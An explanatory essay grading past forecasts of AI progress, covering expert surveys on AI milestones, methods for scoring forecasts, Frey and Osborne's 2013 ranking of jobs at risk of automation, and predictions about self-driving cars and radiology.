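# How well experts have predicted which tasks AI would master first

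## What makes a prediction about AI's order of progress right or wrong?

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions of which tasks machines will learn to do, and when. Since at least 2003, economists have scored jobs by how easily machines could take over their tasks. AI researchers and professional forecasters have also predicted the year by which a computer would translate as well as a bilingual person, fold laundry or do original mathematics. Such forecasts matter to governments, which may have to help displaced workers or guard against dangerous uses of the technology. Many of the predicted dates have passed, so anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened.

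Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016 and asked when AI would manage 32 tasks. The researchers thought a computer would probably beat the best human players of Angry Birds, a video game about knocking down block towers with a catapult, within about four years. They thought work at the level of the top mathematics journals was about fifty years off. The mathematics has come first. By the middle of 2026, AI had proved dozens of theorems, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), and Nature had reported that AI had solved an 80-year-old mathematical problem.

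As of December 2026, nobody has reported a machine that beats the best humans at Angry Birds. An annual contest has long pitted programs against people, and after the 2017 edition TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference* (2017) reported that humans were still undefeated. In *AI meets Angry Birds*, the contest's organisers, Renz, Ge and colleagues (2019), asked whether that would change in 2019. It did not, and *Angry AI Birds* (2022) quotes a statement on the contest's website that no program came close to good human players. In a later comparison by Xu, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepPHY*, a human player cleared 22 of 34 levels, the best AI model cleared 14, and a program that fired at random cleared 6.

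That comparison is more than a year old, and its models had no training on the game, so a system built for Angry Birds today might do far better. But people still outperform AI in some games that are new to them. *Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026) tested 21 to 30 college students per game, and the best students outscored every AI agent overall. The agents won some of the games that require long sequences of actions or exact calculation.

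### Timing, order and use

Anyone checking a pair of dates like these can ask when AI mastered each task, which it mastered first, and whether people then used it for that work. A prediction can be right on one of these questions and wrong on another.

Timing error is the gap between the date forecasters predicted AI would master a task and the date it did. The 2016 researchers expected AI to win at Angry Birds around 2020. It still hasn't, so their forecast was at least six years too early. Their forecast for mathematics was about forty years too late. An order error is a prediction that AI would master one task before another when the reverse happened, and the researchers made a large one by placing Angry Birds before mathematics. The date AI masters a task has no bearing on how much people use that ability. A program could play perfect Angry Birds without changing anyone's job, and a program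 that proves theorems might transform mathematics or go unused, depending on its price and whether mathematicians trust it.

Which answer matters most depends on the decision. A government that can prepare for only one new danger at a time needs the order more than the exact years. A trucker deciding whether to retrain needs to know when companies will use self-driving trucks, and a correct date for the first truck to drive itself on a test track would help little.

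### What counts as mastering a task

Forecasters need something definite to predict, usually a milestone or a benchmark score. A milestone is a described task, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, for which somebody can date AI's first success. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems on which researchers score AI systems. Benchmarks give exact numbers, which makes forecasts easy to check, but they eventually reach saturation, when the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. The practical maximum is often below 100% because some of the problems are faulty. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming problems. Perhaps 5 to 10% of the problems have flaws, and forecasters took about 90% as the ceiling.

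A high score can also overstate a model's skill. Xu and colleagues tested their models on simulated pool as well, and one small model, GPT-4o-mini, cleared every table, as the human player did. When they looked at its shots, they found that it hit the ball as hard as possible along the straightest line to a pocket. The simulation had no randomness, so a shot that worked once worked every time. A forecaster would have been right to predict that AI would match people on this pool benchmark but wrong to predict that it would learn to control a cue ball.

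Whether a milestone forecast was right also depends on whether it was about feasibility, achievement or deployment. A task is feasible when a leading laboratory could build a system for it if it chose to, whether or not anyone would use the result. The 2016 survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build the system within a year of choosing to. A task is achieved when someone has built such a system and demonstrated it. A system is deployed when people rely on it in ordinary work. Years can separate these stages, and laboratories may never attempt some feasible tasks. Angry Birds may be one of these, because there is little money in it, but nobody knows whether a large laboratory would win after a year of trying. The researchers surveyed in 2016 answered a question about feasibility, so their four-year forecast is less plainly wrong than the contest results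 suggest.

People can confuse what AI is able to do with what employers will adopt, even when told to consider only the first. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are more or less made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ, but suggest that the question about occupations may have led respondents to picture employers actually replacing people.

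Economists' methods for predicting automation have similar problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, reviewed these methods and found that most estimate whether a machine could do a task in principle and leave out cost, the reorganisation of work, and what society will permit. Many also fail to distinguish a machine that does the whole task from one that makes a worker faster or lets a less skilled worker do the job. Apart from surveys, the methods produce ratings without dates, which can be checked for order but not timing.

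### Scoring probabilities and scoring order

Careful forecasters state probabilities, and calibration is one of two standard ways to grade them. It measures how closely the stated probabilities match frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Checking this takes a lot of forecasts. When Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, graded the 2016 survey after six and a half years, only one of its 32 milestones had a forecast above 90%, which is too few to judge calibration in that range. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without telling anyone which tasks to expect, by giving every task a 50% chance when half of them happen.

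The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.9 to an event that happens and 0.3 to one that does not. The squared gaps are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the score is 0.05. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, one who always answers 50% gets 0.25, and one who picks probabilities at random gets about 0.33. For example, 70 people on the forecasting website Metaculus answered *Will AI defeat human in the 2017 Angry Birds challenge?* (2016) and together gave the machines a 60% chance. The humans won, so the crowd scored 0.36 on that question, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50%.

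The contrast between the game and the mathematics is also smaller when probabilities are taken into account. The 2016 researchers thought success was as likely as not within four years for the game and fifty for the mathematics. Levermore's table of their answers shows that they also gave the mathematics a 10% chance within ten years, and it took ten years. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, one in ten events given a 10% chance will happen. The Angry Birds forecast is harder to excuse, since they gave it a 90% chance within six years. This pair also stands out because it is so extreme, and one absurd pair out of the 496 possible among 32 milestones is weak evidence about the rest.

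Rank correlation grades the order of a whole list by comparing each task's predicted place with its actual place. The usual formula, Spearman's, is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of tasks and D is the sum of the squared differences in place. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to master four tasks in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and it masters them in the order 2, 1, 4, 3. Every task is one place out, so D is 4 and the result is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. A perfect order gives 1, a reversed one gives −1, and guesswork gives about 0. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander found a rank correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 for a later survey of AI researchers.

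Pairwise agreement, which is easier to picture, is the share of task pairs that the forecaster put in the right order. Four tasks make six pairs. The forecaster wrongly put task 1 before task 2 and task 3 before task 4 but got the other four pairs right, so pairwise agreement is four out of six, or 67%, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing.

A forecast can do well on order and terribly on timing, or the reverse. The table gives an invented example in which AI masters four tasks during 2024.

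| Task | AI achieves it | Forecaster A predicts | Forecaster B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2024 | January 2030 | October 2024 |
| 2 | April 2024 | April 2030 | July 2024 |
| 3 | July 2024 | July 2030 | April 2024 |
| 4 | October 2024 | October 2030 | January 2024 |
| Average timing error | | 6 years | 6 months |
| Pairwise agreement | | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Pairwise agreement should be read alongside the dates, because it counts a reversal of three months the same as one of forty years. A forecaster who is six years late on every task can still get the order perfect, while one who is never more than nine months off can get every pair backwards. Most people would still prefer the second forecaster's advice, because the order of tasks that fall within a year of each other hardly matters.

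### Why graders disagree

Scoring a prediction requires deciding whether and when AI achieved the task, which is often a matter of opinion. The mathematics milestone in the 2016 survey required a system that proves publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", "including generating the theorems to prove". A strict grader could decide that a machine that solved a famous problem set by someone else had not met this standard, even though most people would say it had done the harder part. The forecaster behind Planned Obsolescence predicted in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, decided a few months later that the prediction had clearly failed, and then reconsidered and found the result more ambiguous. Some mathematicians have responded by making the test stricter. For the second round of First Proof, a set of research problems for AI, the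 organisers ran the models themselves with no human help and had 30 mathematicians check the answers, according to Nature.

People judging the same evidence also reach different verdicts. Levermore decided in March 2023 that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks. Alexander, who used a panel of judges, counted that milestone as reached in 2023, the year the researchers had predicted. In a comment under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forum version of Levermore's post, one reader disagreed with two more of Levermore's verdicts, counting speech transcription as not achieved and translation as achieved. The disagreement over transcription arose partly because the reader misread the milestone, holding AI to the standard of the best human transcribers when Grace and colleagues had asked only for the level of a typical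 human. Levermore's best guess was that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, with a range of 7 to 15.

On that count, AI has not yet achieved 22 of the milestones, so the errors in their predicted timing have no final value. Nobody can yet grade the predicted order of any two of them either, which leaves out 231 pairs, almost half the total. An early grading therefore rests mostly on the tasks that AI achieved quickly. The predicted order of Angry Birds and mathematics can already be graded because AI has achieved one of the two, and the prediction is wrong no matter when AI achieves the other.

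Laboratories may also achieve things they do not announce. Levermore counted only public results and warned that this probably made the tally too low. A grader who relies on announcements will tend to date achievements late, and the delay could be long for a task with military or commercial value.

### Who makes the forecasts

Economists mostly predict by dividing an occupation into tasks and rating how well machines could do each one. They combine the ratings into an exposure score, which estimates how much of the occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Because they are interested in wages and employment, their forecasts tend to focus on how AI will be used.

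AI researchers are experts in the technology but, as Grace and colleagues point out, not in forecasting, and their answers shift with the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey, some researchers named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outdoing humans at every task, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, which implied 34 years. Wording also affected the 2016 results. The estimates of four years for Angry Birds and fifty for mathematics come from people who named years. Averaged with the answers of people who gave probabilities, they become 3 and 43.4 years.

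Superforecasters, a term from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, have the opposite strengths. They have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments but usually no special knowledge of the subject. Metaculus similarly gives more weight to users who have been right before. Alexander reports that its crowd beats a simple statistical rule on AI questions, but by a smaller margin than on questions in general. This may be because AI is unusually hard to forecast, or only because the site's questions about it are harder.

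Some studies compare experts with the general public. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters tended to be more optimistic than the public about how AI will affect American life over the next twenty years.

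## Did the 2013 forecast that 47% of US jobs were at risk pick the right jobs?

The best-known forecast made by rating occupations is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the Oxford machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne. It estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, meaning that computers and the machines they control could take over the work. Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and the Bank of England both adopted the paper's method, according to the New Statesman. The 47% total could turn out right or wrong for many reasons. The appendix is easier to check because it ranks 702 occupations from least to most automatable, and we can now compare that predicted order with thirteen years of evidence.

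### The rule that routine work goes first

Frey and Osborne were revising an older rule. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers can do "routine" tasks, meaning those that people can write down as explicit rules. Examples include monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line, moving a windshield into place on an assembly line, and much of what bookkeepers and telephone operators used to do.

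Autor and colleagues counted a task as nonroutine if nobody could write out the rules for doing it, however easy people found it. They therefore classed reading a scrawled cheque as nonroutine, though most adults can do it, along with steering a car through city traffic. They also separated manual tasks from cognitive ones, which gives four groups: routine manual, routine cognitive, nonroutine manual and nonroutine cognitive.

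The rule implies that machines will take over routine tasks before nonroutine ones. It also implies that computers make some workers more valuable. A lawyer who can search past cases quickly and completely can do better research, so cheaper computing should raise the demand for people who solve problems and deal with other people. American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted both predictions. From the 1970s the economy used less labour for routine tasks and more for nonroutine analysis and communication, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that were adopting computers fastest. The shift was small in the 1960s, before most firms had computers.

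Autor and colleagues wrote that creative and flexible work did not "(yet)" lend itself to computerisation. Frey and Osborne thought that machine learning had since expanded what computers could do, because a program given enough examples could learn to read handwriting or sort legal documents without anyone writing down the rules. They argued that, with enough data, it was already largely possible to automate almost any task outside three areas they called engineering bottlenecks.

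One bottleneck was perception and manipulation. Robots struggled to pick out objects in a cluttered room, handle irregular shapes, and recover after dropping something. Frey and Osborne doubted that engineers would fully solve these problems within a decade or two. Another bottleneck was creative intelligence, the ability to produce ideas or objects that are new and valuable. They thought a computer could easily produce novelty, but that it was hard to state what people value clearly enough to program it. The third was social intelligence, which people use to negotiate, persuade and care for others. By then, chat programs had failed for more than twenty years to convince the judges of an annual contest that they were human.

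### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

To begin the scoring, Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers met at a workshop in Oxford's engineering department and discussed which tasks machines could do. They then labelled by hand the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They gave a 1 to 37 occupations, including cashiers, taxi drivers, accountants and dishwashers, and a 0 to 33, including nurses, lawyers, physicists and waiters.

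Next they needed a description of every occupation in the same terms. They took it from O\*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor records the skills and activities that each job involves. They picked nine of its measures to stand for the bottlenecks:

| Bottleneck | O\*NET measures |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces |
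| Creative intelligence | Originality, knowledge of the fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others |

Most of these measures give the level of skill a job demands. Screwing in a light bulb takes a low level of manual dexterity, packing oranges into crates quickly takes a medium level, and performing open-heart surgery takes a high level.

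A classifier then extended the 70 labels to all 702 occupations. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. The kind they used, a Gaussian process, gives each occupation a score, f, close to the scores of labelled occupations with similar O\*NET measures. A formula turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes about 0.95, and −3 becomes about 0.05. An occupation that resembles none of the labelled ones ends up near 0.5.

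To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it rated the first as more likely to be automatable about 89% of the time. That is a high rate of agreement, but with the researchers' own labels. It shows that their opinions followed a pattern in the nine measures. If those opinions were wrong, the classifier would have learned the mistake and applied it to the other 632 occupations.

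Finally, Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7 as high risk and those below 0.3 as low risk, then added up how many people worked in each band in 2010. The high-risk band made up 47% of employment, the middle band 19% and the low-risk band 33%.

Recreational therapists have the lowest probability of automation in the ranking, at 0.0028. Physicians and surgeons (0.0042), elementary school teachers (0.0044) and registered nurses (0.009) are also near the low end. Telemarketers are at the other end, at 0.99, a probability they share with eleven other occupations, including tax preparers, data entry keyers, insurance underwriters and people who sew by hand. Some similar occupations got very different probabilities. Hairdressers, whom the researchers had labelled not automatable, got 0.11, while barbers, whom they had not labelled, got 0.80.

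In *Behind the headline number*, University of Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland (2019) doubted that the people at the workshop knew much about some of the jobs. The workshop gave accountants and auditors a 1, for example, although their tasks in O\*NET include interviewing workers and designing record-keeping systems. Coelli and Borland also objected to the assumption that the data would be available, because collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs.

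Coelli and Borland's sorting of the 70 occupations also shows how closely the labels followed the older rule. They classed 20 as routine, and the researchers had labelled all of those automatable except plumbers. Of the 50 nonroutine occupations, the researchers had labelled 18 automatable. Anything new in the forecast therefore had to come mostly from those 18, which include loan officers, technical writers, fast-food cooks and parking attendants.

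### What the 47% did and did not claim

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Counted from 2013, that period ends between 2023 and 2033. They said they were not estimating how many jobs would actually disappear. They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs that technology might create.

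The researchers labelled each occupation by what the best equipment of the day could do with enough data, and their classifier used no dates, so the forecast's time horizon did not come from the calculation. A probability of 0.9 therefore does not mean a 90% chance by 2033 or any other year, and nobody can check the calibration of the 702 probabilities as they could a weather forecaster's.

The 47% figure also depends on an arbitrary cut-off of 0.7. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of jobs at high risk and found 64% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31% with a cut-off of 0.9.

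In an interview with the New Statesman in about 2020, Frey defended the study by distinguishing jobs at risk of automation from jobs that will be automated, since actual automation depends on businesses, politics and much else. Frey and Osborne (2023), in *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, described the 47% as jobs that "could be automated in principle". This is a fair answer to anyone who read the figure as a forecast of unemployment, and the text of the 2013 study supports it.

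The defence that the study measured only exposure does not cover everything Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013. They suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with machines replacing workers in high-probability occupations relatively soon. They described a first wave that would take most jobs in transport and logistics, along with the bulk of office support and factory work. After a slowdown, a second wave would depend on progress in creative and social intelligence. Coelli and Borland think the slowdown is an artefact of the method, because the formula pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1 and the labels were split almost evenly, so few occupations could land in the middle. But the two waves are still a clear prediction about order, which can be checked.

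### Did the high-risk jobs shrink?

Employment depends on whether employers use a technology as well as on what it can do, so growth in an occupation does not prove that its rating was wrong. But if the ranking captured something important about technology, high-risk occupations should at least have grown more slowly than the rest.

Coelli and Borland compared the forecast's probabilities of automation with the change in American employment from 2013 to 2018 across 701 occupations, giving larger occupations more weight. Employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The full set of probabilities predicted growth better than this two-way split. An increase in probability from 0 to 1 was associated with 6.6 percentage points less growth, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but the probabilities explained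 only 2.4% of the variation among occupations.

They then tested whether the ranking added anything to the rule from 2003. They grouped occupations by whether the work was routine or nonroutine and manual or cognitive, and checked whether Frey and Osborne's probabilities explained any of the remaining differences in job growth. The effect of the probabilities fell from 6.6 points to 2.7 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Nearly all the slow growth was in routine cognitive jobs, such as clerical work, which grew by about 1% while the other three groups grew by 11 to 12%. Frey and Osborne were right about clerks, having put 81% of routine cognitive employment at high risk, but the older rule had already identified clerical work as vulnerable.

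The two approaches differ most on nonroutine manual work, which includes cleaning, cooking and personal care. Autor and colleagues expected computers to have little effect on it. Frey and Osborne placed 49% of it at high risk, but this work grew as fast as professional and managerial work. They gave personal care aides a 0.74 probability of automation, and the number of aides nearly doubled in five years, from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

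Five years is a short test of a forecast that may run for twenty, and employment depends on more than technology. For example, an ageing population needs more care aides whether or not robots improve. But a comparison over a longer period gave similar results. *Oops*, a 2022 article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, compared the risk ranking with changes in employment from 2013 to the end of 2021. Riskier occupations tended to do worse, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the ranking accounted for about 7% of the variation. Employment of insurance underwriters, whose risk of automation was put at 0.99, grew by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, ranked the safest occupation, fell by 8.9%.

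ITIF presented this as a failed prediction that 47% of jobs would disappear, but Frey and Osborne had not predicted that. Its two examples are single occupations from the ends of a long list, and the period includes the pandemic, which disrupted employment for reasons unrelated to computers. The correlation is better evidence, and it points to a weak relationship in the expected direction.

The relationship looks stronger across countries. OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) covers 38 broad occupations in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of the occupations and by 18% in the safer half. The study used the OECD's own risk scores, derived from Frey and Osborne's expert assessment, so it tests the 2013 ranking only indirectly. It also did not compare those scores with the older rule, and clerical jobs again did badly,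 with the steepest fall, 13.5%, among clerical workers outside the main office categories. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk score, but their employment grew faster than that of every other group except computing professionals.

All these comparisons end before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they measure how well the forecast did when employers could automate clerical work with ordinary software but had hardly any language models to use.

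### Why the OECD's figure was so much lower

The OECD estimated that 10% of US jobs were at high risk, compared with 47% in the 2013 forecast. Its average across member countries was 14%. The two estimates rest on much the same expert opinions, so the gap between them reflects little disagreement about what machines can do.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, objected to rating whole occupations because those labelled high-risk often contain many tasks that are hard to automate, and because people with the same job title do different things. One bookkeeper may spend the day entering figures while another advises clients. They therefore used an international survey that asks individual workers what they do at work. They measured how workers' tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then used that relationship to estimate the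 risk for each person. A later version of their work put 9% of American jobs at risk. Nedelkoska and Quintini, in *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), used the same survey with finer occupational categories and measures closer to the original bottlenecks, and arrived at the 14%.

Frey told the New Statesman that the OECD had never published the evidence that variation within occupations explained the gap between the 47% and 9% estimates. Coelli and Borland, who were also critical of the 47% estimate, raised a similar doubt about the 9%. The survey data that Arntz and colleagues used sorted workers into only 39 broad groups and covered a limited set of tasks. Coelli and Borland thought this coarse data explained most of the difference. When a group mixes risky occupations with safe ones, the estimates move towards the middle, and fewer workers pass a high cut-off.

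The lower figure is more plausible as an estimate of jobs that could vanish entirely, since few jobs consist only of automatable tasks. It is of little use for predicting which jobs machines would learn to do first, because both estimates are based on the same labels and any mistakes in those labels would affect both.

### Did machines learn the work in the predicted order?

If the study measured what machines could do, the fairest test is what machines have since learned to do. A decade later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne recalled that they had rated journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects as low risk, and asked whether they had underestimated how much machines could soon automate. By then GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, could write essays and code, and other programs could turn a written description into a picture.

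As of late 2026, AI models write articles and reports, produce illustrations to order, prove new theorems, and often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled developer a day or more. Robots still do little roofing, carpet laying, haircutting or gardening outside demonstrations and special cases. The table compares the probabilities of automation that Frey and Osborne gave to some occupations of each kind.

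| Desk work | 2013 probability | Manual work | 2013 probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art directors | 0.023 | Restaurant cooks | 0.96 |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | Landscapers and groundskeepers | 0.95 |
| Application developers | 0.042 | Roofers | 0.90 |
| Mathematicians | 0.047 | Carpet installers | 0.87 |
| Graphic designers | 0.082 | Barbers | 0.80 |

Frey and Osborne rated the manual job as far easier to automate in all 25 pairings of a desk job with a manual job. So far the order has been the reverse, with machines now able to do a larger share of the work in the desk jobs than in the manual jobs.

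These ten occupations come from the least accurate part of the ranking, so a random sample would make the forecast look better. For example, it gave high probabilities to telemarketers, data entry keyers and proofreaders (0.84), and software can now do much of their work. It gave low probabilities to nurses, dentists and electricians (0.15), and machines still cannot do most of their work. The probabilities also refer to whole occupations, and nobody has automated everything that a writer or a developer does, so the low ratings for desk work have not yet been proved wrong. But the forecast was wrong to rank roofers and cooks as closer to full automation than writers and programmers.

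The text of the 2013 paper was sometimes more accurate than its numbers. Frey and Osborne wrote that software engineers' work might soon be largely computerisable, and that programs could eventually learn from large collections of code to write new programs to a person's specification. That is close to what happened. Yet their classifier gave application developers a 0.042 probability of computerisation, apparently because it used only nine measures of each job, which made work demanding originality look safe and left out what the researchers knew about code. It gave 0.48 to computer programmers, a separate category in the American statistics.

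The forecast was wrong about creative work for a similar reason. Frey and Osborne knew that a machine could learn to read handwriting from examples without anyone stating the rules, but they assumed that for creativity someone would have to state what people value and put it in a program. Language models learned much of what people value from examples too. Developers trained them on enormous amounts of human writing and then adjusted them using people's ratings of their answers, so nobody had to define a good joke or a readable paragraph.

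The high risk ratings for manual work are odder, because they contradict the theory that dexterity is a bottleneck to automation. By Frey and Osborne's own figures, the average manual dexterity score was 36 in high-risk occupations and 22 in low-risk ones. Coelli and Borland traced the problem to the 70 occupations labelled by hand. Those labels had no clear relationship with dexterity but a strong one with originality and social skills. The classifier therefore learned mainly that jobs with little creativity or persuasion were at risk, which included many manual jobs.

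A true bottleneck should also be enough on its own to prevent a job from being automated. If a robot cannot handle shingles on a sloping roof, it cannot replace a roofer, even though roofing needs little negotiation. Coelli and Borland doubted that the classifier was flexible enough to work this way, and a method that trades one measure off against another will underestimate how hard it is to automate any job with a single very hard part.

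Frey and Osborne expected some manual jobs to go anyway, because engineers can change the work to suit the machine. They pointed to factories that build parts of houses indoors, where robots don't have to cope with weather and uneven ground. In 2023 they added the example of lamplighters, who lost their jobs when electricity companies learned to control streetlights from substations, with no need for a robot that climbs lampposts. The argument is sound, and carpet installers could still lose their work even if no robot learns to lay carpet. But as of 2026, such redesign has not yet removed most of the work in the manual trades they rated most at risk.

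### Have the three bottlenecks held?

Frey and Osborne ended their 2023 reappraisal with a new forecast that, without major breakthroughs, the bottlenecks they had described in 2013 would continue to limit automation for the foreseeable future. They argued that developers had already used so much text to train language models that they could not increase the amount by orders of magnitude. They added that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million and that computer chips were approaching physical limits. They concluded that language models might already be close to their best possible performance.

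That conclusion was wrong within three years. In 2023 the notable achievements were exam results, such as a score around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. By 2026 they included original mathematics. The wider forecast is harder to grade because Frey and Osborne attached a condition about breakthroughs without defining what counts as one. Someone could call training models to reason at length before answering a breakthrough, and then say the condition was never met. This makes the forecast of little use for planning.

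In 2013, Frey and Osborne held that jobs requiring negotiation and persuasion would be protected because they depend on social intelligence. In 2023 they limited that protection to work done in person, writing that AI can potentially do any task that someone can do remotely. They argued that trust grows through personal contact and that companies would not leave valued customers to a program that invents facts. This revision changed the forecast for some occupations. Travel agents had an automation probability of 0.099 in the original ranking, but the reappraisal listed them with telemarketers among the jobs expected to vanish. Nothing in the record of 2025 and 2026 contradicts the claim about in-person work, but it is narrower than the 2013 claim and follows almost directly from the fact that language models have no bodies.

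Creative intelligence has proved the weakest of the forecast's barriers to automation. Frey and Osborne argued in 2023 that AI recombines existing work and cannot make conceptual leaps. They wrote that analysing impressionist paintings could not have led anyone to Marcel Duchamp's 1917 idea of presenting a porcelain urinal as art. They also wrote that AI does best where people can say what they want to optimise.

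Mathematics supports part of this argument, since a proof is either valid or not, and a computer can often check it. People also chose many of the problems that AI has solved. But in 2013 Frey and Osborne used mathematicians as an example of creative work, quoting O\*NET's description of the job as "developing new principles", and rated the occupation safe for that reason. An AI that solves a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for 80 years has done something that the original bottleneck ruled out. No one can check the answer in art, so people still have to judge by taste whether AI can do the equivalent there.

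They also wrongly expected that generative AI would still need a person to write each prompt and pick the best result. AI agents now work through long series of steps on their own, although people still set the goals and usually check the work.

Perception and manipulation is the bottleneck that has lasted. Frey and Osborne explained in 2023 that mistakes do more harm in the physical world, where a machine can kill someone, and that streets and homes produce too many rare events for any set of training data to cover. They expected robots to spread mainly in places engineers can arrange for them, such as warehouses. Driving, which they had given as a leading example of manual work that machines would soon take over, is a more complicated case. For other physical tasks the forecast has done well, and AI has had trouble even with the simulated objects in Angry Birds.

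In the reappraisal, Frey and Osborne wrote that jobs that require complex perception and manipulation were still relatively safe, "as we deemed that they were in 2013". The text of the 2013 paper did describe such jobs as relatively safe, but its appendix ranked some of them as high-risk. It gave carpet installers a 0.87 probability of automation, compared with 0.082 for graphic designers.

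## Why did driving and radiology not go as predicted?

Experts first underestimated how soon computers would be able to drive, then overestimated it. In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who had helped propose the rule about routine work, gave driving as an example of what computers could not do. They wrote that a driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to weigh so many things that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" involved. Six years later, Google announced that it had cars that drove themselves in traffic. Executives then promised driverless cars for about 2020, but most missed that date.

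Predictions about radiology, the medical specialty of reading X-rays and other scans, went wrong in another way. Forecasters expected that AI would soon read scans better than doctors, so hospitals would stop needing radiologists. AI has become very good at some of this work, but hospitals are short of radiologists.

### From impossible to almost ready

*Google tests cars that can steer without drivers* (Associated Press, 2010) reported that by October 2010 Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles on Californian roads with little human intervention, although a backup driver always sat behind the wheel. *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (Robohub, 2010), a summary of newspaper coverage, put deployment more than eight years away. That cautious estimate was correct, as Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the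 public in part of Phoenix in 2020.

Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write out the rules for a left turn, but engineers trained software on recorded examples instead. Their *Dancing with Robots* (2013) allowed for this by separating deductive rules, which a programmer can state step by step, from inductive rules, which are statistical equations fitted to past cases. They argued that a computer can take over a task if it can get all the necessary information in a usable form and process it with either kind of rule.

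They still doubted that city driving met the first condition. If a softball rolled into the street, a laser sensor would detect a harmless object three and a half inches wide, but an experienced driver would brake because a child might be running after it. They also noticed that Google had made the problem easier by using hand-edited maps of a limited number of roads and keeping a person on board for emergencies. Waymo still relies on detailed maps and human help, though the helpers now work remotely.

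### The promises for 2020

Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts* lists 26 public predictions from 2012 to 2017, 17 of them for 2021 or earlier. Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) reprints Ford's promise in full, and Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road* lists executives' dates alongside academics'. The table gives some of the best-known forecasts.

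| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Driverless cars on the market by 2018 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2015 | Fully autonomous Teslas ready by 2018 | Missed |
| Andrew Ng, Baidu | 2016 | Large numbers of self-driving cars on the road by 2019 | Missed |
| Mark Fields, Ford | 2016 | High-volume ride-service car with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | Missed |
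| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars by 2021 | Missed |
| Jensen Huang, NVIDIA | 2017 | Fully autonomous cars on the road within four years | Arguably met, in part of Phoenix |

All six worked for companies that stood to gain if investors and customers believed them. People with less to gain tended to give later dates. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at Duke University, told the Wall Street Journal to expect a car that drives itself under all conditions between 2032 and 2047. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since Ford promised only "level 4", a car that needs no driver but works only in certain places or conditions. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project, said in 2016 that the newspapers' estimates of three years and thirty years were both partly right. His was the best forecast of the group, since a driverless service opened in one city four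 years later, and ten years after his forecast most places still have none.

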